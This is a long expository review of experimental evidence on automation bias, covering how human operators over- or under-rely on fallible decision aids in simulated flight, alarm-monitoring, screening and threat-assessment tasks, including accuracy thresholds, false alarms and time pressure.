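# Automation bias in time-pressured military threat assessment: the experimental evidence

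## What automation bias is and how experiments detect it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated alert or recommendation, or to be reassured by the absence of one, more than the system's accuracy and the other available evidence warrant. Psychologists began to describe it in the 1990s, mostly from studies in simulated cockpits. Later researchers found it in radiology, drug prescribing and other work where people see a computer's assessment before they decide. It matters to armed forces because their operators sometimes have seconds or minutes to judge whether something on a screen is a threat, and a computer may have classified it already.

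During the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot missile units mistakenly engaged a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts this among the most tragic consequences of the bias, because the operators accepted the system's threat classification despite having seen signs that it was unreliable. But accidents like these can't show how much of the error came from the computer, because nobody knows what the same crews would have done with the same radar picture and no classification. An experiment can compare decisions made with and without the classification.

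### The task and its vocabulary

In a typical threat-assessment task, an operator's display shows a track, which is a symbol for a detected aircraft with its speed, height and heading. A decision aid labels the track "hostile" and may recommend engaging it. A decision aid is any automated system, AI or not, that gives an operator an alert, a classification or a recommendation. The operator can check the label against other evidence, such as whether the aircraft is following a civil air route, whether its transponder is sending a friendly code, or whether its pilot answers the radio. Each check takes time while the aircraft approaches, and the operator must accept or override the label before a deadline. Other versions of the task replace the track with a drone image or a sensor report of a missile launch, but they also include a case to judge, the aid's output, some independent evidence and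 a time limit.

Operators make a commission error when they act on a wrong alert or recommendation, for example by engaging an airliner that the aid has labelled hostile, and an omission error when they miss an event because the aid did not announce it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) still uses these terms, which go back to the cockpit studies. The distinction is less clear when the aid labels an attacking aircraft "friendly" and the operator agrees. This is a commission error because the operator accepted wrong advice, but the result is a missed threat.

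The behaviours behind these errors are called compliance and reliance. Compliance means responding as if there is a threat when the aid gives an alert, and reliance means assuming there is no threat when the aid is silent. An operator with a good aid should mostly do both. It is also possible to do one without the other, as someone who has stopped believing an aid's alarms may still feel safe whenever it is quiet.

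Automation bias is most often confused with complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tried to integrate the two concepts in a 2010 review, which Jovchevski and colleagues draw on. Complacency is a failure of monitoring, in which people detect fewer malfunctions in a system when it runs automatically than when they control it by hand. Automation bias concerns the decisions people then make. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both to "overtrust in the proper function of an automated system" and give the operator's limited attention a central role in each. An operator who has stopped glancing at the raw radar return is complacent, and the wrong engagement that follows is a commission error. According to the review, the bias grows when the aid recommends a specific action instead of only helping with the analysis, and when it doesn't show the operator how confident it is in each case.

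People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which they reject an aid's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers have documented this especially after people see an algorithm make a mistake, even when it still performs better than they do. Kahn and colleagues attribute a mishap with the US Navy's AEGIS combat system to a bias against the automation. A test that can only detect excessive trust will therefore miss algorithm aversion.

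### The 1999 simulated-flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the founding demonstration of automation bias, an experiment that compared error rates on the same simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, *Automation*, describes the design in detail.

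Eighty undergraduates took part, half with the aid and half without. Each worked alone at a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol aligned with a drifting target. This task was continuous and took the most attention. The second quarter showed a map on which the aircraft passed red and blue waypoints, and the student had to press the button matching each waypoint's colour. The third showed moving gauges that occasionally entered a red zone. The student had to press a gauge's own button if it alone was in the red, or a reset button if three were in the red at once. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing. The last quarter was for the aid, which announced these events and showed which button to press.

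The students faced 100 events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. The aid handled 88 events correctly. For six it gave no prompt, and for the other six it gave a directive that contradicted the gauges or the map. The students who had the aid knew that it could fail in both ways and that every other instrument was always accurate, so they knew the gauge was right whenever it disagreed with the aid.

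| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| Aid silent | 6 | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 3.92 wrong directives followed | no figure |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

The six silent events carry the main comparison. Students with the aid missed 41% of them and students without it missed 3%. The scoring was generous, too, since any response at all, even the wrong button, counted as having noticed. (At one point Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, which does not fit a mean of 2.44 misses out of six; that works out at 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a report on the published article, has the 41% and 3%.)

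When the aid issued a wrong directive, students followed it 65% of the time. Of the 39 students whose scores Skitka tabulates, one never followed a wrong directive and nine followed all six. She gives no comparable figure for the unaided students because they received no directives to follow. Her group totals do allow a rough estimate of how the unaided students did on those six events. Subtracting their correct responses on the ordinary and silent events from their overall score leaves almost exactly six, so either they handled all six remaining events correctly or the scoring credited them automatically.

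According to the published abstract, participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true for the silent events. Over all 100 events, however, the aided group did better by about five points, because the aid helped on most events and hurt performance on the twelve where it failed. This is easy to overlook when people cite the study as a warning. The aided students answered incorrectly on about five of the events that the aid got right and correctly on between five and six of those it got wrong, so their overall score nearly matched the aid's own 88% accuracy even though they didn't simply follow it. The higher average would be little comfort to an air-defence crew if the one event on which the aid failed involved an airliner.

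### Why people follow a wrong aid

According to Aviation Today, Skitka and her colleagues proposed three explanations for automation bias. The simplest is that people save effort by relying on the aid's message instead of scanning the gauges, which works most of the time. The second draws on research into groups, where people tend to work less hard and feel less responsible for the outcome when they share a task; people may treat a computer as a member of the team. The third is that people see the computer as an authority that is smarter than they are, and conform to it as they might to a superior.

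Skitka found that the students underrated the aid, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the authority explanation were the whole story. They put its reliability at about 81 or 82%, both for announcing events and for giving correct directives, when the true figure was 94% for each, yet they still followed most of its wrong directives. The attitude most closely associated with error was the feeling that the aid let them "off-load responsibility", which correlated with both omission errors (0.44) and commission errors (0.66). These correlations come from one small group who answered afterwards, so they are weak evidence about causes, but they fit reduced monitoring better than deference to the aid's authority.

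A person may make a commission error because they never look at the contradicting gauge, or because they look and then discount it. Skitka tried to separate these causes with three written scenarios, in which students read that a computer and a set of gauges disagreed and chose which to follow. She told them how reliable each source was, for instance 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges, and varied the figures so that neither source was more reliable overall. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), 70 students given an aircraft emergency averaged 0.01, 69 given a car fault averaged −0.01, and 61 given a nuclear reactor alarm averaged 0.04. Because students as a group showed no preference for the computer when told of the conflict, Skitka concluded that commission errors in the flight task came from not checking the gauges.

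That conclusion is reasonable for the flight task, but it rests on comparing a live, crowded display with a page of text that includes printed percentages. Medical evidence also points to the other route. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 aided estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a contradicting recommendation, and in 38 of those 67 their own assessment had been right. Jovchevski and colleagues use "strong automation bias" for abandoning a judgement one has already formed in favour of the aid's, and "weak automation bias" for following the aid without consulting the evidence. Making the gauges easier to see should help with the weak form but might do little for the strong one. There is also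 a case between the two, in which a person looks at the contradicting reading but doesn't register it.

The scenarios also suggested a rival explanation, that people favour whichever source recommends action. In the reactor case, students leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (0.36) and towards the gauges when the gauges indicated one (−0.38). This preference was stronger when doing nothing could have released radioactivity. In Skitka's account of the flight studies, the aid consistently recommended acting while the gauges generally implied no action or a different one, so some of those commission errors may have reflected a preference for action. The same problem arises when a threat-assessment aid recommends engaging.

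### What a sound test needs

To detect automation bias, experimenters first need trials on which they deliberately make the aid give wrong advice. When the aid is right, an operator who follows it blindly and one who checks everything give the same answer, so experimenters cannot distinguish them from these trials, however many they run.

On those trials the operator must also have evidence that contradicts the aid. Without it, following a generally accurate aid is the best available guess. Jovchevski and colleagues treat this as part of the concept. A pilot who obeys a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly contradict it, but not if nothing does. Someone with the operator's training must also be able to recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort.

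Researchers also need an unaided baseline, which is performance on the same cases without the aid. The cases must be the same because real aids tend to fail on difficult material, which people also get wrong by themselves. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist, so the automation raised the error rate by 50 percentage points.

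Experiments need to observe what operators do, because their answers to questions may not match their behavior. In another simulation that Aviation Today describes, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, yet they later said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

The last requirement is a group that gets the same advice from a human, which the 1999 experiment lacked. It compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. That supports the claim that having an aid made people miss things, but not Skitka's stronger conclusion that automation bias is unique to automated settings. A human assistant who read out the gauges might have had the same effect. The shared-responsibility explanation predicts this, since it draws on research about people making less effort in the company of others.

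In a hypothetical experiment, operators judge whether each of 100 tracks is hostile, and an automated aid gives wrong advice on ten of them. One group works without the aid and misjudges 12% of the tracks, both among those ten and among the rest. A second group uses the aid and misjudges 30% of the ten, so the aid has added 18 percentage points of error. A third group receives identical advice from a person whom the experimenters describe as equally accurate. If this group also misjudges 30% of the ten, the added error reflects too much reliance on advice in general, rather than on automation in particular. If it misjudges 20%, advice in general accounts for eight of the 18 points and the other ten are specific to automation.

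Experiments should compare AI advice with human advice because people may respond to the two differently. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), who had strangers play a game in which one player decides whether to cooperate after seeing the other's past choices. Among players who had judged the other "very likely" to defect, 6% cooperated when they got no advice, and 44% did when advice to cooperate carried an AI label. The same kind of advice with an expert's label had no statistically significant effect. This suggests that the effect was specific to the AI label, though a direct test of the difference between the two labels would be stronger evidence. The game is also very different from military threat assessment; the experiments with AI advice on targets and strikes come closer.

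Acceptance figures, by contrast, are weak evidence of automation bias. They count how often operators choose the answer the aid recommends, right or wrong, and are what a system's own logs would most easily record. Suppose an operator in the invented example never looks at the aid and is right 88% of the time. This operator agrees with the aid on about 79 of the 90 tracks where it is right, and on about one of the ten where it is wrong, by making the same mistake. The log would show about 80% acceptance even though the aid had no influence. Operators who do change their answers to follow the aid are not always wrong to do so, either: in 29 of the 67 cases where the pathologists deferred to the AI, their estimates improved.

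The choice of denominator can also hide the effect. Students in the 1999 experiment followed 3.92 wrong directives each on average, which is 65% of the six trials where that mistake was possible but only 4% of all 100 events. The pathology study's headline rate of 7% likewise divides 38 harmful changes by all 560 aided estimates, though in most of these the experts may have received no wrong advice. Comparing that 7% with the students' 65% would wrongly suggest that pathologists resist the bias nine times better. A comparison between studies should use the error rate on wrong-advice trials only, minus the unaided error rate on the same cases.

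Experimenters can't include many wrong-advice trials, because operators would soon notice that the aid is poor and stop trusting it. Each participant therefore sees only a handful, and the individual error rates are rough. If all the aid's mistakes are false alarms, experimenters also can't tell deference to the aid from a readiness to act, so some of its mistakes should be false reassurances.

### Whether "bias" is the right word

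Calling a behaviour a bias usually means that it departs from some standard, and researchers disagree about whether following a wrong aid does. Students in the 1999 experiment had an apparently clear standard, because they knew that the gauges were never wrong, but checking the gauges took attention away from the joystick. The aid was right most of the time, and the group that had it scored higher overall. A student who decided to check less often may have made a reasonable trade-off, even though it led to mistakes on the twelve events where the aid failed. Researchers can calculate how much trust a given accuracy warrants, and without that calculation, calling the behaviour a bias partly assumes that people trusted the aid too much.

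Jovchevski and colleagues consider a stronger version of this objection, which holds that people who see the contradicting evidence and still follow the aid may lack confidence in their own judgement and sensibly defer to a system with a good record. They reply that trust is well placed when it matches what the system can actually do, however confident the person feels. In their example, a loan officer judges an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income to be creditworthy, but without much confidence. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with this kind of income, but still defers to it because it has generally been accurate.

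The example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the system. It applies less well to most experiments, where participants know only that the aid is good but sometimes wrong. Someone who follows a more accurate adviser will still sometimes be wrong, and calling each of those errors bias relies on hindsight. The pathologists' 38 harmful changes and 29 helpful ones are better evidence than any single change because they show that deferring did more harm than good, although the margin is small for 67 cases.

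Jovchevski and colleagues also do not count an error as automation bias if an impossible workload or deadline gave the operator no reasonable chance to check. They apply this rule to reports that Israeli analysts spent only a few seconds approving targets that the Lavender system had generated during the Gaza war. To the extent that those analysts had no time to verify the targets, Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. The rule has some merit as a way of assigning blame, but using it for measurement would exclude many of the most important cases. A crew with twenty seconds for checks that take a minute could never show the bias, however many false alerts it followed. An experiment can leave the question of blame open by giving its unaided group the same deadline, so that the comparison shows how many errors the aid adds.

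## How the accuracy of an aid changes what operators do

How much trust an aid deserves depends on how often it is right, but a single accuracy percentage isn't enough to judge this, because an aid can be right about nearly everything it examines and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Researchers need to calculate how often its alerts are correct before they can judge whether operators follow it too much or too little.

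### What an alert is worth

Signal detection theory, the standard way of scoring decisions about uncertain signals, sorts an aid's output into four outcomes. When there is a real threat, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss, and when there is no threat, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do.

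An operator looking at an alert needs a different figure, the chance that this alert is true. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how people use fallible aids, calls it the positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate, which is how often a real threat occurs among the cases the aid examines. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

P(threat | alert) = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

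Suppose an aid has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and it examines 1,000 tracks.

| | Half the tracks are threats | 5% of the tracks are threats |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 450 | 45 |
| Misses | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Correct rejections | 450 | 855 |
| Alerts that are true | 90% | 32% |
| Silences that are safe | 90% | 99.4% |
| All tracks judged correctly | 90% | 90% |

In both columns, the aid flags 90% of threats and 10% of harmless tracks. When only 50 of 1,000 tracks are threats, it gives 45 true alerts and 95 false ones. The share of true alerts is even lower for attacks as rare as those that early-warning crews watch for. As threats become rarer, a track the aid doesn't flag is also more likely to be harmless, so an operator should doubt the aid's alerts but rely on it when it doesn't flag a track.

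An alert from this aid is nine times as likely when there is a threat as when there isn't, so it multiplies the odds of a threat by nine. Odds of 1 to 19 (5%) become 9 to 19 (32%). If the operator then makes an equally accurate independent check and it also points to a threat, the odds rise to 81 to 19 (81%). A check that uses the same faulty radar return as the aid would add much less.

Whether to act also depends on what each mistake costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting is the better choice when the probability of a threat is above this threshold:

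cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing an attacker and firing on a harmless aircraft are equally bad, the threshold for engaging is 50%, and an operator should not engage on a 32% alert alone. If missing an attacker is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10% and the operator should engage on that alert. If firing on a harmless aircraft is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and even the confirmed alert at 81% doesn't justify engaging. Two operators could therefore respond to the same alert in opposite ways and both be right, if the stakes differ.

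Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) point out in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that designers face the same trade-off when they decide how much evidence an aid needs before it gives an alert. Designers often choose to tolerate false alarms. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, describe systems for finding underwater mines that designers set this way to reduce the risk of missing one. If designers lowered the threshold of the aid in the table until it caught 97% of threats, without improving its ability to tell threats from harmless tracks, its false-alarm rate would rise to about 25% under the usual bell-curve model. At a 5% base rate, only 17% of its alerts would be true.

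### The 70% figure

The best-known estimate of how accurate an aid must be to help its users comes from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who in 2007 pooled experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people doing the same task without one. *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), describes their method. Wickens and Dixon scored each of 35 comparisons +1 if the aided group did significantly better, −1 if it did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference, though a few scored +2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the percentage of cases the aid judged correctly. The line crossed zero at 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), and below that level an aid was more likely to hurt performance than to help it.

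*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) still cites a critical threshold of 70–75%, although Rein and colleagues had already given reasons for caution. To set a minimum accuracy for a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close, they repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including experiments and measured the size of each effect, not only whether it was significant. Using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they estimated the crossing point at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

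The interval is wide partly because only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did any harm, and both came from one research group using very similar tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point. Some poor aids helped a great deal. In one visual search experiment, people with an aid that was 67% correct outperformed those without it by about three standard deviations. In the analysis, the 1999 simulated-flight experiment, whose aid was 88% correct, has an estimated effect of zero, although in Skitka's own report the aided students scored about five points higher overall.

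A larger problem is that the percentage of correct judgements is a poor measure of an aid when threats are rare. If 5% of cases are threats, an aid that never gives an alert is correct 95% of the time but detects no threats. Rein and colleagues had a version of this problem with the air traffic tool, which passed the 65% mark when they counted all the aircraft pairs in their data that it had correctly ignored, and failed when they counted none of them.

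The analysis also found no reliable relationship between the share of alerts that were true and how much an aid helped. In another visual search experiment in the data, only 23% of alerts were true, yet the aid improved performance considerably. Suggestions about where to look first may help someone search a cluttered image even if most of those places turn out to be empty, but deciding whether to fire is a very different task.

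How much an aid helps also depends on how well people do the task without it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) notes that people generally improve when the aid is more accurate than they are, though by less than if they always obeyed it. In Rein and colleagues' data, the comparison closest to threat assessment comes from a 2009 combat-identification experiment by Wang and colleagues with student participants. An aid that was 75% correct improved performance by 0.75 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, while one that was 88% correct improved it by 1.59, which was significant. These results are equally compatible with a threshold near 70% and a much lower one.

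### False alarms and misses

Two aids that are both correct 60% of the time can require opposite behaviour from operators. If an aid gives many false alarms but never misses a threat, operators should comply little with its alarms but rely completely on its silence. They should do the reverse with an aid that never gives a false alarm but often misses threats. Papers by Meyer in 2001 and 2004 suggested that people respond roughly this way, with false alarms reducing compliance and misses reducing reliance.

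Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out the gauge's value and compare it with a permitted range that changed on every 30-second trial. A failure occurred on half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also gave a false alarm on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's aid gave no false alarms but announced only eight of the 40 failures. Students with an imperfect aid knew which kind of mistake to expect.

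The table shows the share of trials on which students answered correctly, calculated from how often they agreed with the aid. A dash means the aid never produced that outcome.

| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | – | – | 93% |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | – | 65% | 92% |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 95% | – | 82% |

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms accepted 35% of those alarms. Dixon and colleagues do not report how often unaided students made the same error, but their measure of how well that group told failures from normal readings allows a rough estimate. If the unaided students favoured neither answer, they would have reported a failure on about 6 or 7% of trials without one. The aid therefore seems to have raised the error rate on its false alarms by more than 25 percentage points, even though the students knew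 to expect them, which is evidence of automation bias.

Students with the miss-prone aid overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed, about the same as the 6 or 7% estimated from the unaided group, so there was no sign that the automation caused omission errors. But when the aid was correctly silent, they reported a failure 18% of the time, well above that estimate. If air-defence operators behaved similarly, an aid known to miss attacks could lead them to see attackers that weren't there.

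The false alarms also worsened the students' performance on their other task, tracking. Before any alert or failure on a trial, tracking error averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, 182 with the miss-prone aid, and roughly 100 to 130 with no aid or a perfect one. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance, contrary to the simple version of Meyer's account.

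A more charitable explanation is that students who read the gauge early may have been preparing for a check they expected to make anyway, since the false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert on nine trials out of ten and nearly half of those alerts were false. Eye-tracking data from Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, fit both explanations. People with a false-alarm-prone aid looked more at the raw data and less at their other tasks, but the eye-tracking data don't show why.

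False alarms may also do more damage than misses because they are easier to notice. Someone who isn't watching the gauge may never discover a miss. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two equally noticeable in a simulated task. Their 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid prone to either misses or false alarms. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid, reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone aid, and both kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts.

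This supports Meyer's distinction and suggests that part of the extra harm in earlier experiments came from how conspicuous false alarms were. It doesn't overturn Dixon and colleagues' result, because people can rely on a false-alarm-prone aid more than on a miss-prone one and still rely on it less than they would on a perfect one.

Distrust can also spread between systems. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, asked participants to monitor two drones at once. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. A crew that has learned to doubt one aid might likewise neglect a better one on the same console.

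### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alerts, or to ignore them, after many have proved false. It is the opposite of a commission error, since the operator disregards an alert that may be true. Whether this is a mistake depends on how many of the alerts are true and how much harm a miss would do.

Schuler summarises four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant. The aid's settings stayed fixed and correspond to a hit rate of about 80% and a false-alarm rate of about 40%. The experimenters varied only how common real faults were, so that the share of true alerts ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check the alerts, most either followed at least nine in ten or ignored at least nine in ten. Participants consistently ignored alerts only where half or fewer were true, which is where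 the benchmark recommends ignoring them if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

When Manzey and colleagues let participants check the alerts, participants ignored far fewer of them, even when checking took more effort. This makes sense because checking an alert usually has a much smaller downside than acting on it. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as the effort of a check, and the check settles whether the threat is real in time to prevent a miss. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a threat is above 1%. An operator may therefore be sensible not to fire on an alert with a 32% chance of being a real threat, but is almost certainly wrong not to investigate it.

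False alarms do not always make people less likely to heed warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports a driving experiment in which participants ignored warning sounds of both high and low reliability. It also cites other simulator studies in which drivers complied with collision warnings at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms. Drivers may make little use of a warning when they can see the road themselves.

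Schuler also pooled 22 studies in which people used an aid while doing another task. For each percentage-point increase in the share of alerts that were true, the rate at which people followed alerts without checking them rose by 0.74 points. For each point increase in the share of silences that were safe, the rate at which people relied on silences without checking rose by 0.89 points. Checking fell as accuracy improved, although only three articles supplied the data for alerts and two for silences. People switched from mostly checking to mostly following when about 70% of alerts were true, or about 60% of silences were safe. Schuler notes that the figure for alerts resembles Wickens and Dixon's 70%, but the match may be a coincidence, because Schuler's figure is the share of alerts that are true and Wickens and Dixon's is the share of all cases judged correctly.

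A gradual increase like this could mean that people match probabilities, for instance by following 70% of alerts when 70% are true. With no other evidence, that is a poor strategy, because they would be right only 58% of the time if they followed a random 70% of alerts, but 70% of the time if they followed them all. But an average can also rise gradually when each person switches abruptly from ignoring alerts to following them, and different people switch at different levels of accuracy. The all-or-nothing behaviour in Manzey and colleagues' experiments makes this a serious possibility.

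People may also react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. In a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey, which Schuler describes, unchecked compliance fell by about 25% when the share of true alerts dropped from 90% to 70%. Unchecked reliance fell by the same amount when the share of safe silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. Gérard and Manzey thought participants were especially keen to avoid omission errors. But participants may simply have responded to how much more often the aid was wrong, which was similar in both cases. False alerts tripled, from 10% to 30% of all alerts, and unsafe silences rose 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7% of all silences.

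### Constant and variable accuracy

An aid's accuracy can also change during a shift. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in 1993 with a flight simulation in which participants tracked a target and managed fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system's accuracy stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system detected far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than those with the alternating system did. The difference disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task.

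The likely explanation is that people stop checking when checks keep finding nothing, while a system that sometimes gets worse gives them a reason to continue. Two later experiments that Schuler describes are consistent with this. Manzey and colleagues (2012) found that an aid's errors changed people's behaviour more than good experiences did. Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) had participants classify underwater vessels with an aid that was either correct 75% of the time throughout or switched between 55% and 95%. When accuracy was constant, acceptance rose over the session. When it changed, participants who started at 95% sharply reduced their use of the aid after it got worse, while those who started at 55% increased their use only slowly after it improved.

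This doesn't make a variable aid preferable, because operators may overlook fewer failures in total with a steady one. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a steady aid fails ten times and its operators overlook six of the failures (60%), while a variable aid fails 100 times and its operators overlook 20 (20%). The operators of the steady aid are three times as likely to overlook any given failure, but they overlook fewer than a third as many in total. The 1993 experiment can't establish how much the automation worsened performance overall. Rein and colleagues excluded the experiment from their analysis because its unaided condition was not comparable enough with the aided ones.

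### Whether operators follow aids too much or too little

Researchers who compare people's use of an aid with the best possible use often find that people use it too little. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) reports that most studies of alarm systems had this result, and that people working with such a system often do worse at telling signals from noise than the system does alone. In an experiment by Bartlett and McCarley (2021) that Schuler describes, the aids were correct between 60% and 96% of the time. Participants performed best with the most accurate aids, but the gap between their performance and the best possible performance was also larger with those aids.

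In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students who knew that their aid was perfect could have answered every trial correctly by copying it. They still contradicted it on 4% of the trials with a failure and 7% of those without one. Some of these contradictions may have been slips, since the students were also busy tracking, but the group did not detect failures significantly better than students who had no aid.

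One possible cause is that people underestimate how accurate imperfect aids are, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes. The paper attributes this to an expectation that automation will be flawless, which makes each error look worse. But people can underestimate an aid and still follow its mistakes, as the 1999 simulated-flight experiment showed.

There is also evidence that people rely on aids too much. Wickens and Colcombe observe that when reliability falls below about 75%, people may continue to depend on an aid even though they would do better to ignore it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants accepted 74.6% of an aid's correct advice and 68% of its wrong advice. Their average miss distance was 68.9 when they rejected correct advice, compared with 32.9 when they accepted it. The small gap between the two acceptance rates suggests that participants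 had trouble telling correct advice from wrong advice, so a general increase or decrease in trust would have reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

These findings are compatible if people adjust too little to an aid's accuracy, because they would then underuse very good aids and overuse poor ones. Hutchinson and colleagues found slow adjustment of this kind in a 2023 experiment with aids that were 60% or 90% correct, in which participants initially underused the aid.

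The evidence available for checking the aid matters at least as much. Experiments that find underuse often give participants ambiguous images or signals that the aid judges better than they do, so following it more would improve their scores. In the 1999 experiment, by contrast, any student who looked at the gauges could tell whether the aid was right. An air-defence operator deals with both situations, sometimes within minutes of each other. The operator may be too reluctant to accept a good aid's label for an unclear radar track when there is no other evidence, yet too willing to accept a hostile label for a track that is following a civil air route and sending a friendly code. These errors could offset each other, so that the operator's acceptance rate over a whole shift looks about right.

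## What time pressure does to the checking of advice

Checking an aid's label against other information takes time, and experiments give good evidence that people in a hurry check less. The evidence that they follow more wrong advice as a result is weaker and more mixed, partly because researchers have used "time pressure" to mean quite different conditions.

### Four kinds of time pressure

Under a response deadline, the evidence stays on the screen but participants must answer within a set time. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave novices five or ten seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag contained a gun or a knife.

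Researchers can also limit how long people see the evidence instead of how long they have to answer. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, then asked whether the two faces belonged to the same person. Participants had unlimited time to respond, but they received the advice after the faces had disappeared, so they could check it only against their memory.

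With a running clock, the situation keeps changing while the person decides, and delay is itself a disadvantage. In the naval game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), players had 30 seconds to divide their aircraft between attack and defence while enemy aircraft kept moving. All 26 players in the analysis worked under the same clock, so the game can't show how the clock affected their use of the AI advice.

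Finally, people may have too many tasks for the time available, even if each would be easy alone. This heavy workload leaves them less attention, as well as less time, for each task.

An air-defence crew may face all of these at once. Experiments that change only one of them are less realistic, but they let researchers identify what caused a change in behaviour.

### How a deadline changes a decision

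*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, summarises earlier research which found that people short of time work faster, concentrate on the information they consider most important, and ignore some of the rest. They also tend to stick to a familiar way of solving a problem, even a poor one. Following the aid's recommendation is about as simple a rule as an operator could have.

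Rieger and colleagues observed the loss of checking directly. Their 45 participants saw each X-ray in full for a fifth of a second, then it turned grey and they had to uncover it piece by piece with a mouse. People with a five-second limit searched faster, uncovering 14.7% of the display per second compared with 11.3% for those with ten seconds. But when a bag contained no weapon, they still searched less of it before stopping. The five-second group answered 83.7% of trials correctly, compared with 90.4% for the ten-second group.

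The shorter deadline also made participants rely more on where they expected a weapon to be. Weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image 70% of the time. With ten seconds, participants found them equally well in any position, but with five seconds they did 4.8 percentage points better when the weapon was in the usual quarter. An aid's label could guide a hurried search in much the same way.

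Most of the extra errors were misses. The error rate rose by 9.4 points on bags with a weapon and by 4.0 points on bags without one. Rieger and colleagues interpret this as people demanding more evidence before reporting a weapon. However, the experimenters had told participants that failing to answer in time would count as "no weapon", so some misses may have come from people who ran out of time. Designers of a real system also have to decide what happens if the operator doesn't respond in time, and that choice determines whether late decisions become missed threats or wrongful engagements.

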